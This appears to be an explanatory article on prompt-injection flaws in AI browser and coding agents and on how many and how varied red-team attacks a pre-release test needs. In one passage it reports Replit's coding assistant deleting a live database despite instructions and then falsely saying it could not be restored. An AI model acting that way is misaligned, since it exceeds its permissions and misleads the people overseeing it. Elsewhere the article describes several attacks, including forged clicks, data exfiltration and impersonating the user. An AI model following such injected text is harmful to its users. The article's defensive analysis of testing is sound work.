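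Anthropic's published scores show the gap between the two kinds of evidence. Its help page gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, against a combination of attack techniques Anthropic knows to be effective. Yet Manifold's forged click worked whether the extension was running Opus, Sonnet or Fable. The score may well be accurate, but it measures how often Claude obeys hostile text in what it reads, and the forged click contained no such text.

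The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that Forever Security, another security company, used the same approach to take over assistants that run on different models, in those four browsers and in Claude's extension. Each assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page, and a malicious extension could insert its own code into that page. The attacker's options depended on the product's permissions. In Chrome, the attacker could switch on the camera and microphone, while in Comet the attacker could read files on the computer and control the agent.

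A cautious model sometimes slows this kind of attack. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, which lets users send work from a phone or browser to Claude on a desktop computer. A browser extension could send commands as the user and approve them. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, but went ahead after the researchers posed as the user and reassured it. It could not distinguish their messages from the user's. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire the feature.

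Some cases do not fit neatly into one group. Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's categories, although the model received only approved text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the same flaw as three other attacks published that July. That grouping is a useful warning to customers but a misleading guide to repairs, because training Claude to resist hostile emails would do nothing about an unchecked click.

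### What the companies had tested

Anthropic has published the most about its earlier testing. Before it offered the Claude for Chrome extension to 1,000 pilot users in 2025, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a security message led Claude to delete the user's messages.

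The testers also considered channels that a person would overlook, such as hidden form fields, web addresses and the titles of browser tabs. On four kinds of browser-specific attack, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. But these channels are all places where Claude might read hostile text, and the published results don't cover a different kind of threat, other extensions in the same browser. Anthropic did warn that internal testing could not reproduce the full complexity of real browsing, and gave this as a reason for the pilot.

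A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attacks in a newer, harder test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with all safeguards on, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. This is a sensible way to learn from hostile texts, but fixing a flaw such as the forged click requires changing the extension's code.

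At a conference that same month, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zenity needed only one email and a request to summarise the inbox to extract Gmail messages through Claude in Chrome and share the victim's whole Google Drive. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Zenity had told the companies about its attacks beforehand, so Anthropic may have blocked this one before it ran its tests, or Anthropic's test set may have contained nothing similar.

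OpenAI said less about Atlas. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote at launch that it had done extensive red teaming, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added overlapping safeguards. Willison wrote at the time that the main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent constantly, and he wanted a fuller explanation.

| Case | Reported to the company | What the company changed | What it has said about earlier tests |
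|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Patch in May 2025 | No public account known |
| Comet | July 2025 | Several fixes, at least one of them incomplete | No public account known |
| Cursor | August 2025 | Approval for commands it cannot classify | No public account known |
| Codex CLI | By September 2025 | Sandbox limit set by the user's starting folder | No public account known |
| Claude for Chrome | May 2026 | No patch as of 14 July 2026 | Detailed results for hostile text |
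| Atlas clipboard | Shown publicly in October 2025 | Unclear | "Extensive red-teaming", without results |

Some of these flaws resembled known attacks. Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In these attacks, hostile text makes a model put private data into a web address. A tester who knew those cases could have tested Copilot for the same weakness.

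The pattern continued after the fix. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one, images in it could leak data to an outsider. Willison also notes that Anthropic's overview of how it contains Claude describes the company's failure to anticipate a leak through its own file service. In all three cases, data could escape through a channel the designers had reason to consider safe: a permitted domain, the user's inbox, or the company's own service.

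Companies can also learn from one another's failures. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that when OpenAI released Atlas, it adopted several recommendations Brave had made after examining Comet.

### Meta's support assistant

In a case from June 2026, the attacker was the user. Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Willison doubted that this counted as prompt injection, because the assistant was doing what it had been given the power to do. It could take someone through the whole account recovery process without verifying that they owned the account.

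A tester could have imitated the attack by typing a single dishonest request, but tests based on ordinary use might have missed it. Most people who ask to change the address on an account presumably own the account, so an assistant that complied quickly would score well on tests built from their requests.

The victims were other account holders, who had not used the assistant. The case resembles an email attack in this respect, but the remedy is to check the requester's identity. A defence against hostile emails would not have prevented the harm.

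### OWASP's wider review

Six cases are too few to show which failures are typical. OWASP's 2026 review of agent security covers more. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, company advisories and breach reports, with examples for nearly every category of risk.

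OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of agent risks. This means the technique can contribute to many kinds of failure, not that it causes 60% of incidents. The same label could cover both the forged click in Claude for Chrome and a hostile email.

Coding agents account for 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow tool n8n has published the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. These totals depend on how carefully people look for flaws and how openly a project reports them, so a project with no advisories may just be less thorough. The totals also don't separate flaws that involve the model from ordinary software bugs. For example, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) describes a flaw from a 2026 hacking contest in how Codex handled configuration files,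 which attackers could exploit only if the victim opened a malicious folder.

The review also covers attacks on the software that agents depend on. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to communicate with models. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In another case, a package that connected agents to an email service went through 15 harmless versions before its author added a line that stole data. Testing the product with hostile emails would not have revealed either problem. A test run before a malicious update would also have examined different code from what users later received.

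Two design rules in the review would have flagged some of these products in advance. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have at most two of these without human approval. Copilot and Comet had all three. The rules help less with the Codex bug, because a designer who applied them would have seen a sandbox and assumed it worked.

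OWASP includes one failure that involved no attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore it. An attacker who redirected the assistant could have used the same permissions.

### Demonstrated flaws and known harm

The six main cases are weaker evidence of harm to users than the Meta, LiteLLM and Replit cases, which involved real accounts, real downloads and a real database. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak before the fix, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of the Cursor flaw as "none" in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), but it made that entry on the day the flaw became public. Forever Security's attacks on five products were demonstrations.

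The absence of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed them. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could search its records for signs of EchoLeak. But Cursor's agent runs commands on customers' computers, where the company probably sees much less.

Severity scores rate what an attack could do and how difficult it is, not how many people it has affected. EchoLeak, for example, has a score of 9.3 but no known victims. Attackers needed no technical skill to take over Instagram accounts, and that attack did have victims.

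### What case reports leave out

Researchers publish the attacks that work. Suppose 20 teams examine a product, and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. There is an 88% chance that at least one team finds a flaw to publish, even though each team has a 90% chance of failing. As with bug bounties, nobody knows how many attempts failed, so published attacks can't be used to rank products.

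Researchers also choose products unevenly, preferring famous ones and those with code they can inspect. Many of the researchers in these cases work for companies that sell security products, which makes them more likely to publish alarming findings than reassuring ones. The most reliable cases are those where the product's company confirmed the flaw and released a fix.

A case report rarely shows whether the company missed the flaw before release or knew about it and accepted it, as Anthropic accepted known weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders occasionally see signs that a company has accepted a risk. Manifold also reported that the permission mode in Claude for Chrome could be set through an internal address. Anthropic closed that report, saying that only the extension used the setting, for tasks that users had already told it to run unattended. Some of the companies that Zenity contacted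 also said the behaviour it had found was intended.

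## How many attacks, and of how many kinds, a test would need

A company that wants to find such weaknesses before release has to decide how many attacks to try, how varied to make them, and how many scenarios to test them in. No published study gives a number that is enough, but several measure what testers gain by adding attempts, scenarios or kinds of attack.

### More attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

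1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If a weakness works in 1% of attempts, 200 attempts give an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works in 0.1% of attempts, the same 200 give only an 18% chance. For a weakness that works in a fraction *q* of attempts, a tester who wants a 95% chance needs about 3/*q* attempts, which is the rule of three solved for the number of attempts.

Real results can differ greatly from what this formula gives. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. With *q* at 17.8%, the formula gives 79% after only eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

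The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The 78.6% figure matches successful attacks in 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 has 14 computer-use scenarios. If Anthropic used 14 here too, all 200 attempts failed in each of three scenarios, while in some of the others an attack probably succeeded within the first few attempts.

If attempts are independent and each has a chance *qᵢ* of breaking scenario *i*, the expected share of scenarios broken after *k* attempts on each is the average of 1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two scenarios, and attacks succeed 35.6% of the time in one and never in the other. The average success rate is 17.8%, but even unlimited attempts would break only half the scenarios. In general, using the average rate for every scenario can overstate the expected share broken but cannot understate it.

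### More scenarios

A tester who can run 2,800 attempts could make 200 at each of 14 scenarios, or one at each of 2,800. One attempt per scenario would measure a single-attempt success rate of 17.8% to within about 1.4 percentage points, but would not show how often attackers succeed when they try again.

With 200 attempts at each, the tester would learn how well the product resists a persistent attacker in those 14 scenarios. But if an attack succeeds in 11 of the 14, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios in which one would succeed runs from about 49% to 95%. Making 2,000 attempts at each would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from having so few scenarios. The interval is also valid only if the 14 are a fair sample of what the product does, and testers usually choose scenarios by judgement.

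Every attack in a scenario may fail only because the agent is unable to do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in AutoPI, their automated attacker, by giving the agent each attacker's goal 50 times as an ordinary user request. The share of scenarios in which the agent succeeded at least once is a rough ceiling on the attack success rate. Most evaluations report no such ceiling, so readers tend to assume it is 100%.

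### A stronger attacker

The number of attempts also means little unless you know who made them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that Google DeepMind built from 16 agents working in pairs. The agents post notes for one another and can look up the best attacks found so far. Each agent has up to 20 tries per scenario, for a total of up to 320.

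The researchers ran this attacker on 100 scenarios, changing only the model behind the 16 agents. The table shows how many scenarios it broke within 150 attempts.

| Model running the attacker | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

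A tester who used any of the three Flash models as the attacker would have recorded about 15,000 attempts on Gemini 4 Argon without one success. A better attacker with the same budget broke 13 scenarios, so those failed attempts would not have been strong evidence that the model was secure.

The strongest attacker broke 13 of the 100 scenarios by attempt 150 and 34 by attempt 320, the full budget. If attempts had been independent, the count at attempt 150 would imply at most about 26 by attempt 320. With only 100 scenarios, the gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect from an attacker that learns as it goes. The simple formula gives too low an estimate when the attacker learns and too high an estimate when scenarios differ from one another.

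A test that allows only one attempt misses anything an attacker would learn over several. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, present a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which the attacker sees earlier responses and changes its approach between rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, it succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

None of these studies shows a natural point at which to stop testing. Participants in Gray Swan's Arena were also still finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate late in the competition.

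### The weakest kind of attack

A tester could spend all 320 attempts on variations of one idea. Damianakis and Psounis explain the danger with an inequality. Sort attacks into classes, and let *s(c)* be the share of scenarios that survive an attacker who uses only class *c*, as well as anyone can. If a test includes only the classes in a set *T*, then

min over *c* in *T* of *s(c)* ≥ min over all *c* of *s(c)*

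The left side is what the test can show, and the right side is how often the product survives the class of attack it resists least. They are equal only if *T* includes that class or another that the product resists equally poorly. If a product survives in 95% of scenarios against one class and 40% against another, a tester who tried only the first would report 95%. Even the true minimum can overstate how well a product resists attack, because a real attacker can use different classes in different scenarios.

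Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to one narrow kind of technique, the model survived in only 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker evidently hadn't got the most out of that technique in 150 attempts. An open-ended search may therefore leave a serious weakness largely unexplored, even if that weakness is within its scope.

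To see which attacks a test omits, testers need a list of the kinds of attack. The most detailed list in these studies is PIAtlas, from Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026). It sorts attacks by how the hostile text is built, regardless of the attack's goal or how the text reaches the agent. It has six classes, including social engineering, and divides them into 34 techniques and 131 finer variants. Damianakis and Psounis propose measuring a test's coverage by the classes it exercises instead of the number of prompts it contains.

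Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes. A defence can therefore score almost perfectly without being tested against half the known classes. They also found that three of the classes were far more common in people's attacks on a live defence than in curated collections of attacks.

Testing each technique on the list separately would not cover every possible attack, because real attacks combine techniques. The median text in the curated collections uses three. There are 5,984 ways to choose three techniques from 34, and each combination can be worded in many ways.

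Testing each technique thoroughly also takes many runs. If a technique works in 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Doing that for 34 techniques in each of 40 scenarios would take about 407,000 runs.

### Breaking more scenarios or finding more techniques

Testers with a limited budget can pursue attacks that already work or look for new ones. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI both ways on about 950 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

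One strategy was to start with AgentDojo's stock attack and keep revising it. This broke 67.0% of scenarios, and the successful attacks used 20 of the 34 techniques. The second strategy was to write an attack for every variant in the taxonomy and then revise the ones that failed. This broke only 42.9% of scenarios, but the successful attacks used 31 techniques. By attempt 100, the first strategy had succeeded with all 20 of its techniques, and later attempts only broke more scenarios. The second had succeeded with 24 techniques by then and added 7 more afterward.

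Damianakis and Psounis measure what they call technique coverage, the share of techniques that succeed at least once, which differs from the share a test has tried. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much harder to attack, the broader strategy tried every technique and succeeded with nine, while the narrower one succeeded with five. Each broke six of the 97 scenarios, which is too few to rank the strategies. The two measures still need to be kept separate, because a low share of successful techniques is reassuring only if the test gave the other techniques a fair trial.

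*ASPIRE* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes another automated attacker and measures coverage differently, counting a vulnerability as distinct if it has a new combination of harmful consequence, injection method and environment. The paper reports that a version that only exploited known successes had a higher success rate than one that only explored, but found fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities.

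| Attacker | Strategy | Success rate | Variety among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | Revise one stock attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 techniques |
| AutoPI | Try every variant, then revise | 42.9% | 31 of 34 techniques |
| ASPIRE | Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 distinct vulnerabilities |
| ASPIRE | Explore only | 40.0% | 81 distinct vulnerabilities |

The defences tested in ASPIRE also ranked differently by attack success rate than by number of distinct vulnerabilities removed. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting, but MELON removed the largest share of distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with PIGuard's 12.5%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

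There are reasons not to rely too heavily on coverage. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI from the same taxonomy they use to score it, which favours AutoPI over other attackers. They partly address this by having a language model label each successful text without being told which program wrote it or what technique it was meant to use. They also measured how much the texts differed from one another without using the taxonomy, and on that measure a rival attacker did as well as AutoPI or better in the full set of scenarios.

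Running both AutoPI strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios, only slightly more than the 68.2% broken by the narrower strategy with its full budget of 601 attempts. A company that only wants to know how much of its product is vulnerable might reasonably prefer the narrower search, but the broader one is more useful to a company that plans to fix the weaknesses, because defending against 20 techniques leaves the product open to any others that work.

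The broader strategy took about 305,000 runs and 96 hours of processor time on the researchers' own servers, which is modest by the standards of large AI companies. Trying each variant once, without revising the ones that failed, took about 91,000 runs and reached 26 techniques. Testing a complete product with a larger model would take much more computing per run.

### Larger collections of similar attacks

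Companies train agents on the attacks they find, so a narrow search can also weaken the next version. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, another program that learns to write attacks by trial and error. Each program attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained each model to resist the attacks that had worked, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by having the model imitate correct behaviour.

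PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful texts, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The counts were close against Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,783 texts from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often, with the number of tasks in brackets.

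| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. However, three of the four differences were only one or two tasks, and even the fourth, between 11 and 19, could be chance. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

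He and colleagues think repetition is the likely explanation. Both programs are rewarded for varying their attacks, but they can earn that reward by changing the wording while reusing the same trick. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from an outside source.

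A program's score should keep rising as long as it keeps finding strategies that the outside attacks also used. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE, the researchers' own program, gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar strategy, and it reached about 0.60.

Against agents trained with PIPETTE, attackers with about 250 tries per task broke at most four of the 40 tasks on any of the three models tested. But PIPETTE also trains agents in a new way, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

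An earlier experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite supports the same explanation. When researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A company that reports thousands of successful attacks in its tests may therefore have found thousands of weaknesses or only a few.

### Reviewing the design instead

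For structural exploits, it is often more useful to count the combinations of source, action and destination that an agent product allows than to count attack texts. Suppose the product can read from ten sources, take 20 kinds of action and send data to five destinations. A reviewer can list and check all 1,000 combinations, whereas there are too many possible hostile emails to list. If the reviewer finds that text from strangers can reach an agent that holds private files and can send mail to any address, the company knows what a successful attack could do before anyone has written one.

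This is the reasoning behind David C's advice to judge a product by what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, even when the model is good at resisting attacks. VentureBeat describes a case in which a hidden instruction in a file led Anthropic's Claude Cowork to send out a user's confidential files through a domain the product was allowed to contact. The security firm PromptArmor made the attack work with a small Claude model, and it still worked with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

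In a design review, reviewers can overlook a channel they consider safe, and the code may not do what the design says, as several of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 showed. A review also can't measure how often the model will follow hostile instructions that arrive through a channel the product needs to keep open.

Some designs rule out some kinds of attack in advance. CaMeL has one model write a plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and enforces CaMeL's rules about untrusted data. A hostile email cannot add a step to the plan, however it is worded. Testers still need to check that the rules are right and that the software applies them correctly.

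Placing controls around the model also makes the agent less useful. CaMeL caused the largest loss of ordinary performance on most of the models in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Damianakis and Psounis tested three other systems of this kind, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. They replayed attacks that had worked on the unprotected Qwen model in 351 scenarios. Only 7.7% worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points, enough to make many products unattractive. The attacker didn't adapt to the three defences, so a determined one would probably succeed more often.

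Such designs also struggle with tasks that depend on instructions in the content, which Wang and colleagues found missing from benchmarks. They also control an agent's actions better than its words, and an attacker who only wants a misleading summary may not need the agent to take any forbidden action. For tasks like these, a company still depends on how well the model resists hostile text, so the number and variety of attacks in its tests still matter.

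### Do permissive tests exaggerate the risk?

Many of these tests give the attacker advantages that few criminals have. AutoPI has access to the user's task, the attacker's goal and, after each attempt, the agent's tool calls and visible replies. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their success rates favour the attacker and are not estimates of the risk to ordinary users.

The attacks in the study by Kurakin and colleagues are also less realistic because the attacker's goal is a randomly chosen action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. A model might follow a stray instruction to do something harmless but refuse to steal a file. They chose such goals to measure a model's ability to ignore instructions in what it reads separately from its knowledge of what is dangerous. They also argue that an attacker could chain several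 actions that look harmless on their own.

Test conditions can greatly change the result. In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and their strongest attacker broke 97 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 150 attempts. In a separate trial on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they attacked the same model with those defences on, using a weaker attacker and 25 attempts, and broke six. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the defences alone. But the 97% figure by itself would give readers a poor idea of what an attacker with modest resources could do to the protected model.

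The researchers also measured separately how much the attacker, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained from reading the target's private reasoning. With Gemini 4 Argon as the target, access to the reasoning raised the number of scenarios broken within 150 attempts from zero to eight out of 100. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the number rose from 27 to 39.

The reply to this objection is that permissive tests serve a different purpose. Damianakis and Psounis argue that once a model resists most stock attacks, testers still need to find out whether any technique breaks it, and that the best way to do so is to use a well-informed attacker with many tries. Attackers can also gain access to better models over time, and the results for Gemini 4 Argon suggest that this alone can allow attacks to succeed in a scenario that looked safe.

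A stricter test with fewer attempts would not measure the risk to ordinary users either, and it would miss more weaknesses. The objection is a good reason to describe the test conditions fully, but not to stop at 20 attempts.

### What researchers recommend reporting

Damianakis and Psounis say that a success rate should be reported with its attempt budget, and they report their results at a range of budgets. Readers can then use the result for the budget that matches the attacker they worry about. Kurakin and colleagues likewise report survival at 150 attempts and at the full budget.

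VentureBeat advises companies that buy agents to ask for attack results by surface and by number of attempts. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

For coverage, Damianakis and Psounis want benchmark developers to publish which techniques their attacks use and to include every class. They want anyone who evaluates a product or a defence to report coverage and results for each class alongside the success rate, so that readers can see which kinds of attack were tested to support a claim of robustness. They also warn that coverage depends on the taxonomy, which will grow as people catalogue new techniques. If a test covers 31 of 34 techniques today, the same test could cover a smaller share of next year's list.
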